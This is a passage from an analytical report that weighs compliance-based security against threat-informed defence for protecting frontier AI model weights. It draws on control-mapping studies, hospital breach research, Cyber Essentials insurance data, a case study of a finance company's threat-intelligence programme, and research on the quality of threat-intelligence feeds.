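| Configuration settings | Turn off transfer tools that nobody needs |
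| Boundary protection | Cap the total amount of data that can leave in a day |
| Malicious code protection | Find the program that cuts up and sends the files |
| System monitoring | Add up small transfers over days or weeks |

The links give little guidance on how to apply these controls. The centre lists the same seven controls against disguising stolen data as ordinary traffic and against sending it at scheduled times. Yet a daily cap on volume would hinder a thief who disguises the data, while an alarm for large single transfers would miss one who splits it up. A developer could have all seven controls and still lack the setting that matters, a limit on the total amount of data sent over time.

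*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) used an earlier version of the table to count how much of ATT&CK the catalogue covers. It compared 298 controls with 188 techniques and with the records of 669 attackers (125 criminal groups and 544 malicious programs). Only 101 controls were linked to any technique, and 53 techniques were not linked to any control. Coverage was also uneven, with system monitoring linked to 120 techniques and half of the 101 linked controls linked to six or fewer.

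Twenty controls covered 134 of the 135 techniques that were linked to any control. On average, they addressed 72% of the techniques used by 98% of the catalogued attackers. Rahman and Williams recommend that organisations without any controls start with these 20. Most are familiar measures, such as managing accounts, limiting staff access, fixing known flaws, scanning for new ones, and monitoring systems. Thirteen overlap with another well-known list, the Center for Internet Security's top 20 controls. Ranking controls by what attackers do therefore mostly selects measures that a good compliance programme would already include, at least for the ordinary attacks that make up most of ATT&CK.

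Many of the uncovered techniques are ways of looking around after a break-in. Of 29 such techniques, 19 had no linked control. More than a third of the catalogued attackers search through files and directories, which a thief would probably have to do to find the weights. This searching is hard to forbid because engineers do it routinely in their work. By contrast, all nine techniques for getting data out had at least one linked control.

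The headline counts make the catalogue look worse than it is. The centre left nine of the 20 control families out of its mapping, including physical security, personnel security and incident response, according to its *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope*. A control without a link may therefore still be valuable. Background checks and locked server rooms, for example, matter a great deal if an employee tries to steal a disk. The centre also excluded techniques that attackers use before they break in, such as researching the target. These account for 16 of the 53 uncovered techniques, and Rahman and Williams accept that a defender can hardly prevent what attackers do on their own machines.

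Other choices make coverage look better than it is. The centre links whole controls and ignores the optional additions that NIST calls control enhancements. Two-person approval is an enhancement of access enforcement, so a developer with ordinary access rules gets the same coverage as one that also requires a second person to approve every bulk copy of the weights. Rahman and Williams also warn that a link does not show whether a control stops a technique fully or partly, or is enough by itself. In a related mapping of controls that help systems withstand attacks, MITRE (2022) calls the listed effects "testable hypotheses" for penetration tests. A developer can use the tables to choose what to test, but a high coverage figure does not replace testing.

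### Standards for AI systems

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that an AI security standard should specify which components need protection, what threatens them, and how much protection is adequate for each. The components it lists include model weights and training data. By this measure, the best-known AI standards are incomplete as security standards for developers, partly because they were written for a broader purpose.

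ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Like ISO 27001, it covers the management system, so a certificate is evidence that a developer has processes for handling AI risks, but not of how hard its model weights would be to steal. Siponen's objection therefore applies here too. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares ISO 42001 with the EU's AI Act and with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such comparisons help companies avoid duplicate paperwork, but agreement between frameworks on a topic isn't evidence that any of them is strict enough.

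*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) finds every area of guidance in NIST's framework at least partly applicable to such models, though some areas deserve higher priority. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which promotes a rival standard, objects that an organisation can follow the framework completely and still not know whether its system is safe enough to use in, for example, a hospital. Both can be right, because guidance can be relevant throughout without setting a threshold for what is safe enough. A developer trying to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service needs such a threshold.

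NIST's planned overlays come closer to what developers need, because they adapt specific security controls to AI. NIST (2026) published an outline of the first one in January. To write it, NIST's staff start from a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, match controls to those attacks, note which controls an organisation on the moderate baseline should already have, and adapt the controls to how the organisation uses AI. The result is a list of controls chosen using knowledge of attacks. Some of the controls also require threat-informed work, such as modelling threats during development and reusing what the organisation learns about them.

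The outline covers 11 example controls, six of them outside the moderate baseline. It doesn't change the wording of any of the 11 requirements. For ten it adds only explanation, and for the other it also suggests when to scan for vulnerabilities, partly at intervals the organisation chooses. NIST describes the list as incomplete and has asked for comments on the level of detail, so later drafts may be stricter.

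This first overlay is for organisations that use predictive AI, for example to forecast when machines will break down or to screen job applicants. Applying it to a frontier developer would be a mistake, because it assumes a moderate-impact system and a frontier weight store would need the high baseline. Its notes on preventing data theft suggest that a leak may do less damage during development and training than after release. The opposite may be true at a frontier developer, because the training cluster holds the newest and most capable weights.

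The overlay for AI developers is due later in the series, which will also address model weights. NIST intended to release the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project's page still listed only the original concept paper and the January outline. By then NIST had renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order required agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Frontier developers release new models several times while NIST writes one set of overlays.

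### The defence that catalogues are meant to be tailored

Defenders of catalogues can reply that much of this criticism assumes a use the catalogues were never meant for. NIST expects each organisation to adapt a baseline to its own systems and threats, and invites users of its AI guidance to adopt "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. On this view, it is not a flaw that 197 of the controls Rahman and Williams examined have no link to an attack technique, or that the baselines leave out two-person approval, because a developer can add any control it needs from the catalogue.

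This is a good answer to the complaint that general standards ignore differences between organisations, and some organisations do tailor well. New York City went beyond the tax standard by adding a board that reviews every change to its systems and a tool that raises an alert whenever a new device joins the network. But the grid expert had also audited facilities that did only what their standard required.

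Tailoring also allows the self-serving risk ratings that a fixed list guards against. A developer can decide that no state wants its weights, drop the expensive controls and still pass its audit. An overlay avoids this by having experts tailor the controls once for all developers, and one group has already drafted an overlay for SL5, the most demanding of RAND's security levels. NIST's outline, however, lets organisations apply its controls on an "as-needed basis", which leaves the decision to the developer. Auditors can hold developers to an overlay only if the overlay specifies which controls are mandatory and who may grant an exception.

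## What breach and insurance records show about compliance

A gap in a standard does harm only if attackers use it. Researchers study whether compliance makes a difference by comparing organisations' security practices with reports of data breaches and with claims on cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer attacks. These studies are observational. An experiment on a single control can assign it at random, but here organisations chose their own security, and those that chose well may differ in many other ways.

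Much of the research concerns American health care, because US law requires health organisations to disclose breaches and an industry database lists the security technologies hospitals use.

### Security tools in American hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They expected hospitals to adopt technology either substantively, by building a practice into their daily work, or symbolically, by taking it on for appearance. Symbolic adoption is like putting an alarm company's sticker in the window without having an alarm, which may deter burglars until they learn that it is a bluff.

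The researchers counted how many security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, up to 10. They matched these counts to 938 breaches, mostly from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. When a health system had a breach, they counted it against every hospital in the system, so the 938 include some incidents more than once.

No database records whether a hospital adopted a tool for show, so Angst and colleagues had to infer it. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years. It rose steeply in one group, while in the other it rose until 2006 and then stayed roughly flat. Hospitals in the steep group were more often old, small, for-profit or religious, part of smaller health systems, and slower to take up new technology, all as the theory predicted.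 Contrary to the prediction, teaching hospitals tended to fall into the flat group. With six of seven predictions correct, the researchers labelled the steep group symbolic adopters and the flat group substantive adopters.

The table converts their estimates into odds (the chance of a breach divided by the chance of none).

| Hospitals | Odds of a breach in 2005, per additional tool | Yearly change in that ratio |
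|---|---|---|
| All | 40% higher | up 2% (weak evidence) |
| Substantive | 46% higher | up 2% (not statistically significant) |
| Symbolic | 11% lower (not statistically significant) | up 6% |

Carried forward to 2013, these estimates mean that each additional tool was associated with about 70% higher odds of a breach in the substantive group and about 40% higher odds in the symbolic group. Hospitals with more tools had more recorded breaches in both groups, so the study is not evidence that tools prevented breaches where staff took them seriously. Angst and colleagues accept that the substantive group did not improve, but they see its advantage as avoiding the symbolic group's decline.

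For hospitals with an average number of tools, the model estimated about the same risk in both groups in 2005. The symbolic group's estimated yearly risk was 1.5 percentage points higher in 2006, 9 points higher in 2009 and 38 points higher in 2013. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals, about 2%, had a recorded breach in 2013, so a group with such a high risk can hardly have contained more than one hospital in twenty.

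A more serious problem is that the model grouped the hospitals using their breach records, so one group was bound to do worse. The hospitals' characteristics are better evidence, but they allow other explanations. An old, small hospital may have outdated computers and little money, which would put it at risk however sincerely it used its security tools. Nobody visited the hospitals to see what staff did with the tools.

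Symbolic adopters and those that integrated deeply did not differ significantly in breach risk in 2005, and by 2006 the symbolic adopters were already doing worse. These published estimates give little support to Block's statement, in an interview with the University of Alberta, that symbolic adopters have fewer breaches in the short term because deep integration causes mistakes at first.

The study also doesn't compare compliant hospitals with non-compliant ones. All US hospitals had to follow the same health privacy law, HIPAA, which requires safeguards but lets each hospital choose its technology. For an auditor of an AI developer, the study is mainly a reason not to measure security by the number of installed tools.

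### Voluntary and required investment

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) examined whether it matters why an organisation invests in security. It compared proactive investment, made before any security failure, with reactive investment, made after one, and organisations under legal pressure with those that were not. A Temple University course summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, gives the sample as 2,386 health-care organisations between 2005 and 2009. Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with breaches from 2005 to 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515, partly because Kwon and Johnson did not count a health system's breach against all its hospitals.

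They estimated how each kind of investment changed the rate of failures. These results come from a version of the analysis that measured investment by its estimated cost:

| Factor | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|
| One more unit of proactive investment, no legal pressure | 4% lower |
| One more unit of proactive investment, under legal pressure | 1% lower |
| One more unit of reactive investment, no legal pressure | no detectable change |
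| Legal pressure itself, for an organisation with no security investment | 79% lower |

The second row counts against compliance, since legal pressure removed about three-quarters of the benefit of proactive investment. One explanation in the Temple summary is that organisations under a mandate try to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats they face. The last row is evidence for regulation, although few organisations invest nothing and the advantage shrinks as investment grows. Both results would make sense if rules bring the weakest organisations up to a minimum but make further spending less well targeted.

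*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), a later study by the same researchers, came closer to testing the effect of a certificate. It matched hospitals that had formally attested to meeting government standards for electronic health records, which included protecting patients' data, with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, but not for other changes around the time of attestation, such as the arrival of a new security chief.

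The effect depended on the type of breach. Attesting hospitals had fewer external breaches in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by insiders, which is relevant to AI developers concerned that an engineer could be bribed.

Managers' ratings of their organisations' compliance were a poor guide to breaches in *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), which covered 250 health-care organisations. The ratings, on a scale of one to seven, accounted for only about 1% of the variation in breaches that the organisations' security practices had left unexplained. In the simpler of two analyses, organisations with more auditing policies had higher ratings but not fewer breaches, while those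 with more prevention policies had fewer breaches but not higher ratings. The research was still in progress, and the organisations reported their own breaches.

Compliance may help most at organizations with the weakest security. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance had no effect on actual security at those with mature operations. Compliance did improve protection at the worst hospitals, according to Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*. Kroll sells security services and helped produce survey data that the study used. A frontier AI developer with a large security team is probably more like the mature hospitals, but one that has grown from a small laboratory in a few years may still have some of the weaknesses of the less mature ones.

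Outside health care, *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 US-listed companies for eight years. It likewise found that investing in security measures alone may not prevent breaches, and that companies also need greater awareness of threats and countermeasures.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The most favourable figures for a fixed list of security controls come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014. It requires firewalls, securely configured devices, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. An assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and also tests a sample of its systems for Cyber Essentials Plus.

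Officials chose the five Cyber Essentials controls by studying attacks, so the scheme is threat-informed even though assessors check it for compliance. Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) that a forerunner of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were not cutting-edge, and at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

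Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites an NCSC estimate, from 2022 claims data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. By late 2024 officials were using a newer figure, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. Clark, then cyber security minister, presented this figure as proof that the scheme works in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

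This evidence is not proof. Anne W attributes the 92% figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification, and that company has an interest in the scheme's success. The government, which commissioned the evaluation, also promotes the scheme. The insurance covers only £25,000 and is open only to organisations with turnover under £20 million, far smaller than a frontier AI developer.

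Certified firms might also have made fewer claims than others even without the certificate. Many that Pye Tait Consulting surveyed thought they would have put the controls in place anyway. Suppose certification has no effect, and careless firms claim five times as often as careful ones. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms will still make two-thirds fewer claims per firm.

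Such differences would have to be extreme to explain all of the 92%. Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless, the careless firms would have to claim more than 12 times as often as the careful ones. Some firms also had little choice about certifying. In the survey, 35% of users said their main reason was that government contracts required it. The scheme probably prevents some claims, but these figures are not enough to estimate how many.

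Clark also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, 8% of 315 users had noticed such a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

Newer data on who certifies makes a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms look even less fair. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) combines official figures for the year to June 2026 with the number of British employers. About 52% of large employers received certificates, compared with 24% of medium-sized ones, 7.4% of small ones and 1.4% of the smallest. In November 2026, the government introduced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized businesses, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). Firms that certify only because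 of the discount should be more like uncertified firms than earlier applicants were, so their insurance claims would be a better test of the scheme.

More elaborate certificates do not guarantee that an organisation has basic security controls in place. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls that Cyber Essentials requires. The sample is small, but the result fits the criticism that ISO 27001 certifies a management process.

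### What claims can show about individual controls

Insurers and brokers also use insurance claims to recommend particular controls. They know which customers lost money and how much, which breach lists rarely record. But they sell insurance and often security services, and they profit when customers' precautions prevent claims. Their rankings of controls also reflect the losses their policies cover.

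In a press release, Athens CEO's *New Resilience Report Gives Healthcare Leaders a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2026), the insurer Resilience, for example, recommends spending on the risks with the greatest financial consequences, and singles out continuous anti-fraud training and two-person approval of bank transfers. Two-person approval is also a leading candidate for protecting model weights. Its success against payment fraud is only indirect evidence for that use, because a fraudster relies on deceiving one employee, whereas an intruder might bypass the approval software.

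Fraud features so heavily because many customers claim for it. BGI's *Cyber Claims Insight 2026* (2026), a summary of a report by the insurer Coalition, attributes 58% of claims to hijacked business email and fraudulent transfers. A developer that ranked its controls by such claims would put preventing fraud ahead of protecting its weights.

Claims have become rarer among large and mid-sized companies in the UK and Europe, according to figures from the insurer Chubb reported in Insurance Times (2026). Between 2020 and 2025, claims per 100 policies fell from 5.29 to 1.75 among companies with annual revenue above £740 million, and from 3 to 1.51 among mid-sized companies. Better security may be part of the reason, but an insurer can also reduce claims by turning away risky customers or making customers bear more of each loss.

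### Certified once, compliant on the day

Critics of compliance often point out that a company was certified when it suffered a breach. Defenders reply that it can't have been compliant at the time, or the breach would not have happened. Usually the critics are relying on the company's state when it was assessed, and the defenders are talking about its state when it was breached. A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts a year, and a company that met every requirement in January may have a forgotten account or a missing update by June. A payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues about companies that put off repairs until an inspection is near. Such companies may be compliant only around the time of the audit.

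The defenders' reply is hard to test, because an investigator who searches a large standard for a failure will usually find one. If all 851 controls in PCI DSS 3.2, the payment-card standard, apply to a company and each independently has a 99.9% chance of working on a given day, the chance that at least one is failing is about 57%. More than half of such companies would therefore be non-compliant on an average day, including many that never suffer a breach.

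The useful comparison is therefore between companies that had breaches and similar companies that did not. If 57% of both groups were non-compliant, full compliance would make no difference. If 90% of companies with breaches were non-compliant, compared with 57% of companies in general, non-compliant companies would be nearly seven times as likely as compliant ones to have a breach. A claim that every breached company was non-compliant proves little without the rate of non-compliance among other companies.

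Investigators must also establish what failed before the attack. An intruder may turn off logging or create new accounts, and the investigation is likely to be more thorough than the last audit. In Kwon and Johnson's 2013 study, breaches reduced compliance at the mature hospitals while compliance had no effect on security, so compliance and breaches can be related even if compliance doesn't prevent breaches.

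For an AI developer, the remedy is to check important controls continuously. Software can test every hour whether one person alone could copy the weights, and record the results for auditors and investigators. Investigators could then tell whether a control failed before or after an intrusion.

### Who notices breaches, and who causes them

Good detection makes an organisation look worse in breach records. If one hospital suffers four intrusions and notices one, while another suffers two and notices both, the second is safer but has twice as many recorded breaches. This may partly explain why hospitals with more security tools had more breaches in Angst and colleagues' data, since their count of tools included intrusion detection. They cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. They also suggest that new security systems, or publicity about them, may attract hackers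 by signalling that a hospital has valuable data. They tried to rule out the possibility that breaches were causing hospitals to buy tools by relating each year's tools to later breaches, and each year's breaches to later tools. The results barely changed.

Insurance claims have a related weakness, because a company can claim only for a loss it has noticed. A certified firm with good monitoring may discover losses that a careless firm would miss, which would make certification look less effective than it is. The certified firm may also get a real benefit from stopping an attack before it costs enough to claim for.

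Most attackers in these records are probably criminals looking for easy victims. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that in a British government survey for 2025/26, phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into revealing information or opening harmful files) affected 38% of businesses and ransomware 1%. Simple controls work well against criminals who send thousands of such messages, because they don't need any particular company to fall for one and can easily try another.

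If criminals respond to one firm's certification by attacking other firms instead, the certificate protects that firm partly by shifting attacks to others, and claims would fall less if every firm certified. Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study is some evidence against this. According to the Temple summary, investment had larger effects across whole US states than within single organisations, which suggests that one organisation's security also helped others. Neither effect would help a frontier AI developer much, because a thief who wants its newest model has few other places to get it.

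### From ordinary criminals to states

The records reasonably support the view that a short list of basic controls protects a company against ordinary criminals if it keeps them working all year. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the NCSC's 2026 annual review traced 88% of incidents at large British organisations to four familiar routes: flaws in internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. An AI developer that leaves these routes open is vulnerable to attackers with modest skills, however much it knows about foreign intelligence services.

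Basic controls may also stop some state-backed attackers. The same review found that these attackers mostly exploited known vulnerabilities in recent incidents, just as the attacks that led to Cyber Essentials had used ordinary techniques. A developer that installs updates promptly would at least force such attackers to find another way in.

But the incidents that the NCSC knows about are a biased sample, because investigators are more likely to discover clumsy intrusions than skilful ones. They also reflect only what attackers needed to do against those victims. A state that got into one company through an old flaw may use a zero-day against a better-defended one. Pye Tait Consulting notes that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

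A state that quietly copies model weights may leave no trace in these records, because the files are still there, nobody demands a ransom, and there may be no patients or customers to notify. With so few developers, even a clean record would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If five developers each went four years without a theft, and would certainly have noticed one, that record would still be statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as 14% per developer.

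## What studies of organisations using threat intelligence show

Breach lists and insurance claims record which tools or certificates an organisation had, but not whether anyone there studied its attackers and acted on what they learned. Evidence on that question comes mainly from surveys and interviews with people who use threat intelligence, measurements of the data that vendors sell, and one detailed account of a company that reorganised its security around intelligence.

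### A finance company that changed its approach

The company (pseudonym Greenback Financial) is a multinational with 60,000 staff in 34 countries and a market value of more than $50 billion. Its global cyber strategy lead ran the change and then evaluated it with two academics. This is action research, in which the investigator tries to solve an organisation's problem while studying it.

Greenback's defences were already good by ordinary standards. It had leading vendors' firewalls, intrusion detection and antivirus software, and a 25-person security operations centre that operated 24 hours a day. Its systems produced about 20 billion security-related log entries a day, which software reduced to alerts for the analysts to sort. The strategy lead thought the centre was good at working out what had happened and how, but worse at working out who was attacking, why, and when they might attack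 next, and that it did not learn from attacks on other companies.

Greenback set up an intelligence team of four to six people, which collected information from police and security agencies, commercial vendors, and a closed group of intelligence specialists in the financial sector. The team told analysts which internet addresses to block and how to interpret alerts, compared its predictions with what senior analysts were seeing, and told security leaders about new attackers whose methods might get past the company's defences. The strategy lead said the company then stopped attacks earlier and focused its efforts better.

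Outside the IT operations division, little changed. Installing a security update often meant taking a system offline, and the managers who owned the systems wanted to keep them running. They had to consider the risk of waiting, but nobody could make them install the update. Most accepted the risk, and the share of fully patched systems fell below 40%. Specific warnings about attacks persuaded some managers to act. Others thought the warnings were speculation, and each false alarm made them trust the security team less.

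The strategy lead blamed a culture of compliance, in which people treated the percentage of updates installed as equivalent to security. But the 40% figure is at least as much a sign of weak compliance. A company that enforced a deadline for owners would have patched far more systems without knowing anything about its attackers. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, because a research team midway through a long training run has a strong reason to put off an update.

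### Who trusted the intelligence

The strategy lead then commissioned a survey of 231 people who had recently dealt with the security teams about threat intelligence. Of these, 93 replied: 65 in operational roles, 17 managers, nine senior managers and two executives. A separate team at the company analysed the answers to limit the strategy lead's influence on the results.

On average, confidence in the intelligence fell with seniority. Operational staff trusted it most, especially material that came in a consistent format every month, such as vulnerability scans. They had less confidence in written advisories. Managers found intelligence useful for immediate work, such as responding to an incident, but less useful for long-term planning. Executives rarely received any. People at all levels spent a lot of time working out what the material meant, and complained that it was fragmented or contradictory.

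The pattern is plausible, but the finding about executives is based on only two people. The survey also excluded anyone without recent contact with the security teams, so it probably overstates how much the company as a whole valued intelligence. Many respondents said they engaged with the intelligence staff reluctantly, out of obligation. Employees can evidently treat threat intelligence as a formality, as they can an audit.

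### Making managers answer for the risk

Greenback responded by turning intelligence into an internal service. It hired specialists from the defence industry to find out what each business manager needed and explain the reports. It replaced several reporting systems with one digital platform. It also began including attackers' intentions in its risk ratings, which it judged from an attacker's capability, how attractive a system was to that attacker, and how exposed the system was.

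Greenback also moved responsibility for cyber risks from the security function to the managers of each business area. Its risk teams had to review every earlier decision to leave a vulnerability unfixed if a known attacker was now targeting it. An AI developer could copy this rule directly. If it let a team postpone an update on the training cluster and a criminal group started exploiting the flaw a month later, the exemption would come up for review at once, and an auditor could check that it had.

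The evaluation, which the strategy lead co-wrote, gives several kinds of evidence that the programme worked. Incident responders spent more of their time on the early stages of attacks and less on the late ones. Their responses became more targeted, and the company found weaknesses it had not known about. The evaluation also qualitatively describes changes in five operational indicators and compares real attacks from before the programme with similar ones afterwards.

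The three authors deny that adopting intelligence directly causes better security performance. Yet they also conclude that the company's security improved significantly and measurably, and that it could not have done so without effective use of intelligence. They had no similar company or division without the programme to compare it with. The later attackers may have been less skilled, or the company's other defences may have improved.

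Even if the programme helped, the threat intelligence may not have been the reason. Making managers responsible for unpatched systems could have improved security by itself, and a compliance programme can assign that responsibility too. The strategy lead was also judging his own work. He drew on his experience at several organisations, so Greenback may not match any one company exactly.

### How far intelligence travels in other organisations

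Greenback's early difficulty in getting intelligence beyond the IT division seems to be common. *Cyber-threat intelligence for security decision-making* (Ainslie, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research and practice and found that few organisations had adopted threat intelligence, and that those that had mostly kept it within IT operations. Most of the literature was about technology, with much less on how decision-makers use the results. One of the reviewers also worked on the Greenback account, so the review is not fully independent support for it.

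Newer surveys describe similar problems. Flare's *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey*, a vendor's summary of a survey of almost 500 security professionals, reports that security chiefs generally accept that the intelligence is accurate but struggle to decide what to do with it. ISACA's *Building a Threat-Led Cybersecurity Program* cites a larger survey, commissioned by Google Cloud, which sells threat intelligence. Of the more than 1,500 professionals surveyed, 61% felt overwhelmed by the number of intelligence feeds, and 59% had trouble checking whether threats were real or relevant.

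The two surveys differ somewhat on whether accuracy is a problem, perhaps because their respondents had different roles. Analysts who have to act on thousands of entries soon find errors that a security chief reading a polished summary would have little reason to suspect.

### What the feeds contain

Many organisations buy or download feeds, which are lists of indicators. Indicators are technical traces that attackers leave, such as internet addresses, website names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. The feeds included public lists, a paid service that combined more than a hundred sources, and a closed exchange run by Facebook.

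Most indicators appeared in only one feed. The feeds also varied greatly in size. Among those listing computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, one contained about 361,000 addresses and another 1,572. Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in two periods two years apart, so these problems persisted as the market matured.

The size of a threat-intelligence feed is a poor guide to its quality. Li and colleagues define a feed's accuracy as the share of its entries that belong there, and its coverage as the share of what should be listed that the feed includes. Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so researchers can often calculate only an upper limit for each measure. For example, if a feed lists 1,000 addresses and 50 are known to be harmless, its accuracy is at most 95%, and may be much lower if many of the others are harmless too. If researchers know of 20,000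 addresses that the feed should contain, its coverage is at most 5%.

How accurate threat intelligence needs to be depends on how it is used. An analyst investigating an intrusion can tolerate some wrong entries, but a firewall that blocks every listed address will cut off legitimate services. AI developers that rent computing power should be especially careful, because a harmless customer may take over a cloud address that an attacker has given up, and blocking it could interrupt the developer's own work.

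### What expensive intelligence adds

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading vendors of paid threat intelligence, in a market where top suppliers charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences normally prevent customers from showing the data to researchers, but one member of the team worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both vendors. The vendors supplied 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators between 2013 and 2018.

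The two vendors' data overlapped very little with each other or with four large free feeds. The vendors might have been following different attackers, so Bouwman and colleagues compared their indicators for 22 groups that both said they tracked. Only 2.5% to 4.0% of these indicators, depending on the type, appeared in both vendors' feeds. Those that did appeared in the second feed about a month after the first, on average. The researchers treated indicators as valid for 360 days, compared with 30 in Li and colleagues' study, so their method was more likely to overstate the overlap than to understate it.

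A rough calculation shows what such a small overlap could mean. Suppose each vendor independently finds the same share *c* of a group's indicators, and that all indicators are equally easy to find. Both vendors then find *c*² of the total, and at least one finds 2*c* − *c*². The overlap is therefore

*c*² / (2*c* − *c*²) = *c* / (2 − *c*).

On these assumptions, an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% means that each vendor saw only about 5% to 8% of the indicators. The true share seen could be higher, because vendors with customers in different countries or industries will see different parts of the same group's activity.

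If a group uses separate servers for each victim, a complete list of the servers it used against banks will not help an AI developer detect an attack on its training cluster. Reports of how the group behaves once inside a network are more likely to be useful.

Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. The interviewees valued carefully selected information because it saved analysts' time, and they mostly judged it informally. Cost hardly mattered to them, and they seemed less concerned about missed threats than the researchers had expected. They also used the intelligence to raise staff awareness, inform business decisions and search their networks for hidden intruders, so the contents of a feed are only part of what customers pay for.

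Saving analysts' time is a sensible aim for a company that faces thousands of minor threats. It is riskier for a developer whose main fear is one successful theft, because analysts may be satisfied with a smaller feed that has few false alarms but omits the group trying to steal the weights.

Shared data can sometimes fill gaps in existing threat detection. Bouwman and Le Pochat's *Helping hands* studied a large volunteer community that shared threat information during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems already covered only 25.1% of the pandemic-related web domains the community listed, compared with 58.4% of the domains on its whole blocklist. The community was therefore adding information about a new kind of threat, although a domain that nobody else has listed may be a false alarm.

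### Weak methods and ignored warnings

Oosthoek and Doerr (2020), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, blame many of these faults on poor analytical method. Analysts borrow terms from government intelligence work but rarely explain how they apply them. Most start from whatever alerts arrive, when they should test rival explanations, and vendors often hide where their data came from. The article is a commentary, so its examples are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

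Attackers can exploit weak analysis. When malicious software disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, analysts at first linked it to North Korea because its makers had planted false clues. They later attributed it to Russia. Vendors also cause confusion by giving the same attackers different names, and Oosthoek and Doerr list ten for Russian military intelligence hackers alone. An AI developer reading reports from several vendors could easily mistake one group for several and overestimate how many attackers it faces.

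Commercial interests affect which attackers vendors write about. Reports about foreign states make good publicity, while ordinary criminals may matter more to the average customer. Vendors also tend to write more about their own country's rivals. The focus on states is partly useful to a frontier developer, but reports chosen for publicity are a poor basis for estimating how likely those states are to attack, or for comparing the threat they pose with the threat from insiders.

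Organisations can still fail to use good intelligence. In June 2015, investigators published an internet address that intruders had used to control malicious software inside the German parliament's network. Russian state hackers used the same address in attacks on the US Democratic National Committee, the World Anti-Doping Agency and Germany's Christian Democratic Union that came to light in 2016. Oosthoek and Doerr argue that an alert for this address would have exposed the intruders much earlier. The failure is easier to see in hindsight, because a huge number of such addresses were in circulation. Even so, organisations with similar enemies could have agreed to check their logs whenever one of them published such details, a simple rule that an auditor could verify.

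Frontier developers may be better placed to share threat intelligence. Oosthoek and Doerr observe that as industry sharing groups grow, members become less willing to contribute because they don't want to support freeloaders. A group of five or six developers should more easily notice who contributes nothing, although its members are also direct competitors.

Commercial threat intelligence has revealed campaigns that no single victim could have identified from its own logs, because vendors have sensors in many customers' networks. A US government report cited evidence from the security company FireEye that the same operatives had broken into four semiconductor and chemical companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in April and May 2016. A chip designer or AI company that learned of this at the time would have had good reason to look for the same methods in its own network.

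### Scoring a threat-informed programme

The feed studies mostly measured addresses, domains and file fingerprints. Threat-informed defence concentrates on attack techniques, so the poor quality of many feeds does not refute that approach. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has tried to measure the approach as a whole with INFORM, a scoring model that it released in January 2026 and that replaced a spreadsheet-based model from 2024.

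*From Insight to Impact* (Cunningham and Valenzuela, 2026) explains that the model that preceded INFORM gave the same credit for tracking malicious addresses as for tracking attackers' behaviour. INFORM awards more points for tracking behaviour. It has 22 components in three dimensions, each with its own weight.

| Dimension | Weight | Components | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat intelligence | 35% | 7 | Relevance to the organisation; speed of reaching staff |
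| Defensive measures | 40% | 10 | Detection rules; incident response; decoys to mislead intruders |
| Testing and evaluation | 25% | 5 | Planning of tests; relevance to actual attackers |

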